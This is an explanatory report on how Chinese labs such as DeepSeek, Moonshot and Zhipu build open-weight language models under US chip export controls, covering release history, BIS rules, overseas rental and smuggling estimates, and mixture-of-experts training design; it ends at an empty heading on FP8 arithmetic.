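# How labs short of chips build open-weight AI models under export controls

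## What are open-weight models, and which labs build them under export controls?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make it work. The best-known chatbots mostly run on closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's computers while people use them through a website or programming interface (API). Since 2023, a group of Chinese labs, most prominently DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, has published large language models that anyone can copy, alter and run. Throughout that time, United States export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods abroad or forbid it outright, have limited which AI chips these labs can buy.

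### Weights, tokens and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that computation, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

Pre-training sets the weights, which start out random. The training software runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The aim is to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team,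 Yandex, 2026) describes pre-training a fairly small model on 17.5 trillion tokens.

The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. In some of this training, the model imitates worked examples. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

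A lab can post-train the same base more than once, and in 2026 several labs did. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is its earlier Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", according to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi site. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The Beijing lab Zhipu kept the base of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. Xiaomi did the same with its MiMo models, according to Brand and Lambert's running survey of open releases, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). A new version number is therefore weak evidence that a lab has pre-trained a new base.

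Most of the large models from these labs are mixtures of experts, which split much of the network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Such a model has a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion, or under 4%, are active. Model names often include both counts, as in Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

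Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in hours of chip time. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each active weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the software works out the correction. For Yandex's model, with 3 billion active parameters and 17.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It ignores post-training and the extra work that very long texts cause.

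Running a finished model needs only the prediction step, which takes about 2 × N operations per token. Serving a model therefore uses as much compute as pre-training did once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 52 trillion in Yandex's case. For a lab with a popular service, running the model can easily take more chips than training it did, and a chip shortage affects both.

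The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use, because the machine must hold every weight in case the next token requires it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and the machine needs more memory for the text it is processing. Anyone can download the model, but few people own hardware that can run it. Qwen4-35B-A3B needs about 35 gigabytes, also at one byte per weight, and works with the common tools for running models on a personal computer.

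### Open weights and open source

The labs and the press often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, change it and rebuild the program. Downloaded weights are closer to the finished program. A user can run them and alter them by further training, but cannot tell from them what text they were trained on or repeat the process that made them. Few large models meet the definition of open-source AI published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the usual definition for software. The AI definition requires the weights, the training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

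A release may contain any of the following:

- Weights, for the base model, the post-trained model or both. Yandex published a base model, which suits developers who want to do their own post-training.
- Code for running the model. Basic code nearly always comes with the weights. Labs usually keep the software they use to serve millions of customers cheaply, so DeepSeek's release of its own, DeepInfer, in October 2026 was unusual. Brand and Lambert count it as the first time a leading lab has shared such a system.
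- Training code, and the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi published some of these with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is rare for a model of that size.
- Training data. Very few developers of large models release it. Nvidia, the American chip company, is an exception and publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models.
- A technical report. The best of these describe the design, the training stages and even experiments that failed, and they are the main reason outsiders know how the Chinese labs work. They remain the developer's own account.
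- A licence, which sets what users may do. DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, noted. Alibaba used the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Zhipu wrote its own licence for *GLM-5.3*.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi typically supply weights, running code and a report, and keep the data. "Open-weight" describes that package accurately.

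Weights alone are still very useful to another developer. Yandex's previous large model, introduced in October 2025, began as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. Instead of training a model from scratch, Yandex continued pre-training Alibaba's on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian.

### The labs

Eight Chinese developers matter most here. Four began as AI start-ups and four are large technology companies with other businesses.

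| Lab and model family | Owner and funding | Recent open-weight model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Start-up; backers include Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November 2026 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Former start-up; shares trade in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3 | Launched August 2026 |
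| MiniMax (M series) | Former start-up; shares trade in Hong Kong | MiniMax-M2; unclear for the newer M4 | October 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Public e-commerce and cloud company | Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 |
| Tencent (Hunyuan, Hy) | Public games, messaging and cloud company | Hunyuan-A13B; unclear for the newer Hy4 | June 2025 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Public phone, appliance and car maker | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By October 2026 |
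| Huawei (Pangu) | Employee-owned telecoms and chip company | Pangu Pro MoE | June 2025 |

The resource constraints on these labs differ a good deal. A start-up such as Moonshot is short of chips and, compared with its American rivals, short of money, and it depends on investors and paying users to cover its computing costs. Opening a model can help with funding. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that Zhipu's share price jumped when it opened the model in June 2026.

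Alibaba and Tencent have large profits and their own data centres, but they lack permission to buy the best hardware. In November 2026 Oracle reportedly cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under pressure from the US government, according to TechNode. No start-up on the list could have considered a deal of that size. The big companies also have to divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and their own products, so their model teams can use only some of the chips they own.

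Xiaomi is also rich, though it came to large models later. Brand and Lambert report that it spent far more on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro than for the previous version, and that the new model topped Artificial Analysis's independent ranking of open models in October 2026. This makes a severe chip shortage seem unlikely, at least in post-training.

Unlike the other labs, Huawei is also a supplier to them. It designs the Ascend chips that Chinese labs use in place of Nvidia's, and it announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on them. Its own models are less prominent than its hardware. Huawei and Zhipu are both on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence, so they face restrictions on top of the general rules for China.

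Alibaba builds Qwen and is also an investor in Moonshot, as SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) noted, although the two companies compete for the same users.

Russian labs also face export controls, which the United States and its allies tightened sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Yandex is the clearest example of a Russian lab that publishes weights. Its 2026 model has 80 billion total parameters, and the company trained it from scratch after about six months of development. The Alice AI Team still drew on Chinese work, using an attention mechanism (the part of a network that relates tokens to one another) called Kimi Delta Attention and a technique called Attention Residuals. According to Kimi, Moonshot built Kimi K3 on both. Published designs can therefore help a lab under separate sanctions, even when it no longer needs another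 lab's weights.

Open weights are not peculiar to countries under controls. Besides Nvidia, the American start-up Reflection released Beam 1.0, with 501 billion parameters, in 2026.

### Releases from 2024 to December 2026

DeepSeek-V2 first drew wide attention to what a small Chinese lab could do cheaply, and models have since grown more than tenfold in total size. The dates for DeepSeek's later models come from the company's release list (DeepSeek, 2026).

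- May 2024: DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion total parameters and 21 billion active.
- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total and 37 billion active.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, a model built on V3's base that reasons at length before it answers.
- July 2025: Moonshot's Kimi K2, with about a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active.
- 24 April 2026: a preview of DeepSeek-V4. Its smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion total and 13 billion active.
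- 27 July 2026: the weights of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, eleven days after Moonshot announced the model. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reported the release.
- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion total parameters. It uses 8 billion of them on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes.

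Total size is a poor guide to a model's quality. DeepSeek (2026) reported that its September model, V4.1-Flash, scored higher than its previous flagship, V4-Pro. The company began to retire V4-Pro before the larger V4.1-Pro was ready.

Kimi K3.1, Qwen4 and GLM-5.5 were also due for release by the end of 2026. Moonshot followed its usual pattern with K3.1 Pro, offering it through its own service on 23 October and publishing the weights about two weeks later.

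Alibaba launched its new flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, on 16 November but, unlike with earlier Qwen flagships, kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It did release the weights of the far smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, at first only for subscribers, and said it would release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). It had not released GLM-5.5 by early December. According to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, Zhipu's management expects GLM-5.5 in December, with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times the size of Zhipu's current base model.

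DeepSeek, the lab most closely associated with open release, has also attached conditions to it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that under a policy of 3 December 2026, a model needs one approval before it goes onto DeepSeek's own service and another before the company publishes the weights. DeepSeek could therefore offer a future model on its service without making it available to download.

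## What do the chip controls forbid, and how much compute do the labs have?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires a licence to send China AI chips above certain technical thresholds. It normally refuses licences for the best chips. After each of the first two rounds of rules, in 2022 and 2023, Nvidia designed a chip for China that stayed just under the new limits. Chinese labs also rent chips abroad and use chips made in China, and smugglers bring in more, so the rules alone are a poor guide to how much compute the labs have.

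### The 2022 limit on links and the H800

The rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. A chip had to have a processing score of at least 4,800, where

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip gets the same score if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The controls covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

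Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training large models, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule only just covered it. The newer H100 was far over the processing limit and well over the link-speed limit.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links alone. It kept the H100's processing speed, cut the links to 400 GB/s and sold the chip in China as the H800. BIS had included links because training spreads a large model over many chips that constantly exchange results, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting. But engineers can reduce the waiting, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), but didn't ban the H800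 until October 2023.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | First limit that covered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | October 2023 |
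| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | October 2023 |

### The 2023 and 2024 rules

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed and kept the processing score, renaming it total processing performance (TPP). Any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping somewhat weaker chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

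Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it under all of these limits. By RAND's figure, it calculates 6.7 times more slowly than the H100, and it is a poor chip for training. But BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This made the H20 a good chip for running models, because a model generating text repeatedly fetches its active weights from memory, and memory speed often limits how fast it runs.

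The 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese lab's subsidiary in Singapore needed the same licence as its parent.

In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. The rule covered stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM in production. It mainly hurt Chinese chipmakers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. RAND considered the rule late because news of the plan had come out in July 2024, giving Chinese companies five months to stockpile. The rule applied to memory sold separately, so a Chinese buyer could still get 96 gigabytes of HBM inside each H20.

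### Reversals on the H20 and H200

The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. BIS imposed the requirement through letters to chipmakers. The letters reportedly set bandwidth limits of 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. The H20 far exceeded the memory and combined limits.

Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to restart China's shipments of critical materials, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia still sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to company results cited in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

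President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 13 January 2026 with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and the GB200 and GB300 systems, exceed these limits and remain barred.

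The change could matter a great deal because the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing speed. The conditions include a 25% tariff, outside testing and a 50% cap on volume, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a summary by the data-centre contractor Introl. The cap ties a chipmaker's sales in China to its sales in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips (IFP, 2026). That would be about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that China could make in 2026. Actual sales could be lower, because each one still needs an American licence and a buyer that the Chinese government allows to make the purchase.

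### China's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips

China's government has tried to steer companies away from even the chips that the United States permits. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. In September it reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres must use domestic chips. DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes this directive as part of an effort to build up Chinese suppliers.

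That directive does not apply to a private lab that builds or rents its own data centre, but other limits seem to. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) described Moonshot as having got round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Officials often give companies this kind of guidance privately, so it is hard to tell how strict it is or how long it lasts.

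### The rules in force in December 2026

During 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on direct sales to China and tightened those on Chinese companies' access to chips elsewhere.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips that would have covered most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences, and some may have bought Blackwell chips without them over the next year. At the end of May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that these subsidiaries had needed licences all along in every country except the United States, Quartz (2026) reported. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it was unclear how many had been shipped, according to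 NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a larger change when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China. BIS will consider applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

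"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

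A lab can still do useful training below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, which 760 chips could supply in roughly five months. Today's larger models would take much longer on so few chips.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. None of the changes listed in the rule's summary affects the H200 policy.

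One large gap in the controls is inside the United States. Chinese companies may build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that sellers need no licence to supply Chinese firms on American soil (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). He expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year, including one that would write the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months.

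### Chips bought legally or made in China

Export controls restrict sales and transfers, so a lab may keep using chips that it bought before a rule changed. DeepSeek's well-documented cluster of 10,000 A100s predates the controls, and RAND suggests that this early stock helped the company develop its efficient methods. The H800s it used for V3 were also legal when Nvidia sold them. In January 2025, the outside research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has nevertheless named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

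Chinese-made chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, are the other source that does not depend on a new American licence. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, because their makers probably used American technology without permission. RAND notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies, the bare processors inside finished chips, for Huawei. But the United States has little power to stop a lab in China from using Ascend chips, and China's government encourages their use.

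### Rental abroad

Renting was legal because BIS treated it as a service. In a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the bureau held that providing computing power over a network was not an export of the computer, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A provider could buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, and a Chinese lab could use them from Beijing. The November rule controls the supply of chips to the data centre, so BIS does not have to treat the rental itself as an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so past deals could still be disputed.

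The known deals are large. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* lists 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Chinese company INF Tech rented in Indonesia, and $1.2 billion in contracts that gave Tencent 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection. These accounts are secondhand, but they are specific, which makes them more useful than general claims about a loophole.

Dolphin Research estimated in October 2026 that about 70% of the frontier pre-training for Moonshot's Kimi ran on GB200 and GB300 systems rented overseas (*政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？*, Huxiu). It reported that most of the rest ran on Nvidia chips in China, and that domestic chips were used mainly for post-training. It attributed this to industry research but did not say who supplied it.

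A US official's accusation partly supports these claims. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reported that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Kratsios gave no percentage, and Moonshot has not publicly confirmed or denied the 70% figure. It is therefore reasonable to think Moonshot did a good deal of its training abroad, but the exact share is uncertain.

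Kratsios called all of this a breach of export rules. Buying the servers would have broken the rules, since the United States bars Blackwell sales to Chinese companies, but renting them in Thailand was probably legal at the time. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House made the accusation without coordinating with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began a review a few days later. The staff listed countries where smugglers moved chips to China separately from countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely, because only the smuggling was illegal.

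The November rule has put this supply at risk. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues, and banks have paused loans for related projects. A lab that relied on rented compute for most of its pre-training would have to find a licensed provider, move the work to China or use data centres in the United States.

### Smuggling

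On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part and said it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

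Huang's testimony establishes that smuggling happens, since he had every reason not to admit it, but it gives little indication of the scale. McGuire wrote that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company at the centre of the inquiry, and got evasive answers.

Megaspeed also shows how hard it can be to separate smuggling from legal rental. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by The New York Times, noted that a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on Chinese-headquartered firms. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later, though it had no customers and no experience in the business. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers supplied the chips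 without a licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

Alibaba could legally rent the chips that Megaspeed kept in Southeast Asia if Megaspeed really was a Singapore company. If a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, the sellers needed licences to supply it. In either case, any chips sent on to China were smuggled. Investigators have not yet established how many chips stayed in Southeast Asia and how many went to China.

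Nanos and colleagues, who work with SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. This gap alone is weak evidence, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts only in the Chinese figures. Many of the servers are also unrestricted.

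The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about what an AI server costs and far more than an ordinary one. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain this, because the January policy covers chips shipped directly from the United States. The trade visible in public statistics is estimated at $11 billion or more in 2026. At eight chips to a $400,000 server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which might draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years or from routes that appear only in the firm's private data. Large-scale smuggling is very likely, but the 1.5-gigawatt total could be far off.

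### Estimates of compute by lab and country

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. The conversion divides a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The measure leaves out memory, links between chips and software, so it can overstate the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Basis |
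|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early cluster of 10,000 A100s | about 3,000 | RAND |
| Tencent's rental of 15,000 Blackwell chips | about 34,000 | Introl |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | Satellite images and company data |
| AI chips China could make in 2026 | about 250,000 | Derived from IFP |
| H200s that US rules could allow | up to 1 million | IFP |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China (1.5 GW) | 1 million or more | Nanos and colleagues |
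| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre | about 1.2 million | Derived from Epoch AI |

The conversions use published chip speeds. The 1.5-gigawatt conversion assumes that each H100, including its share of the server and network, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The rows overlap and do not add up to a national total.

If the smuggling estimate is right, China has received restricted Nvidia chips with several times the computing power its own industry can produce in a year. Together the chips would roughly match the largest single American data centre. American companies have many other sites, and RAND noted in early 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had access to hundreds of thousands of leading chips.

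The best-documented Chinese data centre is Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its computing capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, and projects that another building will bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December. In November 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the site had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, in Tennessee. A Google site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centres, and Horinger reached that size two years later. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, but it belongs to Huawei, and a single lab may not have the use of all of it.

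DeepSeek plans to build its own gigawatt-scale data centre in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and buy at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Huxiu. At Huawei's stated speed, those chips would equal about 81,000 H100s, as much as Horinger has now. Delivery would take at least 18 months.

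## How do the labs train large models with less compute, and what does it cost?

A lab that cannot buy more chips can design models that need less calculation, or get more useful calculation out of the chips it has. The compute needed for pre-training is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. Labs want to train on as much good text as they can find, so their largest saving has come mostly from cutting the active parameters, using mixture-of-experts models that run only a few percent of the network for each token. The Chinese labs have also sped up the arithmetic, reduced the time chips spend waiting for data, and found ways to reach a lower loss with the same compute.

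### How a mixture of experts processes a token

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have their own set of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one. Training determines what each expert does, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

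In DeepSeek-V3, each of these layers has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the calculation. The model represents a token entering the layer as a vector u, a list of about 7,000 numbers, and a small component called the router uses u to select the eight routed experts.

1. The router scores every expert. Expert i has a learned vector eᵢ of the same length as u, and its score is sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ). The dot product u · eᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
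2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small adjustment that keeps the experts evenly busy.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The layer runs the shared expert and the eight chosen ones, and adds their results to the original vector:

output = u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

A shared expert saves space because many of the routed experts would otherwise each have to learn the processing that helps with almost every token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that this common processing tends to end up in the shared expert because that expert trains on every token. Kimi K3 has two shared experts in each layer.

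### Keeping the experts evenly busy

Without some correction, routing tends to collapse. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so the few that receive the most improve, score higher and receive still more, while others learn almost nothing. Uneven routing also wastes chip time, because the experts are spread across many chips and the rest must wait for the busiest one to finish each layer.

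Developers used to fix this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use added to the normal training loss. This gives training two goals, and a penalty strong enough to even out the load can make the model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek replaced most of the penalty with a bias bᵢ for each expert. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one. The router would then pick an expert with a score of 0.58 and no bias over one with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the weights gᵢ still come from the original scores. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", although V3 kept a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

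The fixed step works less well with more experts. Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts in each layer and uses 16 of them per token. At that scale, a large step makes the biases overshoot and a small one makes them lag behind. Moonshot's replacement, Quantile Balancing, calculates each bias directly. In a batch of 896,000 tokens, for example, each expert should receive 16,000. The software calculates how far each token's score for an expert is above or below the score needed to enter that token's top 16. It then sets the expert's bias so that the expert would enter the top 16 for 16,000 tokens, and applies the new biases at the next training step.

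DeepSeek kept its own method in V4. It also used experts in the first few layers, where V3 had one ordinary feed-forward network per layer. In these layers, a fixed rule, rather than a learned router, assigns experts to each token based on its ID (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

### Total and active parameters

The table applies the rule of thumb to the main models. It omits a compute figure for Moonshot's K3 because the company's launch post did not include a token count.

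| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 3% | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
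| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | unclear | unclear |

If V3 had been a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, pre-training would have taken about 18 times as much compute. A fairer comparison is with a dense model of similar quality, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on most tests. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 250 billion operations per training token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

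Before building K2, Moonshot tested how far sparsity could go by varying the total number of experts while keeping the number of active experts fixed. K2 has 48 routed experts for each one it uses. Moonshot's fitted curves showed that, to reach the same loss as K2's design, a ratio of 8 would need 1.69 times as much compute, a ratio of 16 would need 1.39 times, and V3's ratio of 32 would need 1.15 times, according to the Chinese-language explainer *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025). The savings shrink as the ratio rises, and K3 raised it only to 56.

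Sparser models also need more memory and send more data between chips. To limit the traffic, K3 compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the routed experts.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have used their compute savings differently. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter less pre-training compute than V3, and in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Flash also trained on more than twice as much text, so the improvement may not come entirely from its design. Moonshot built a much larger model, K3, which uses more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, most open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters while their developers worked on post-training, and Moonshot scaled up because it expected open models to fall further behind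 closed ones unless their base models grew too.

### FP8 arithmetic

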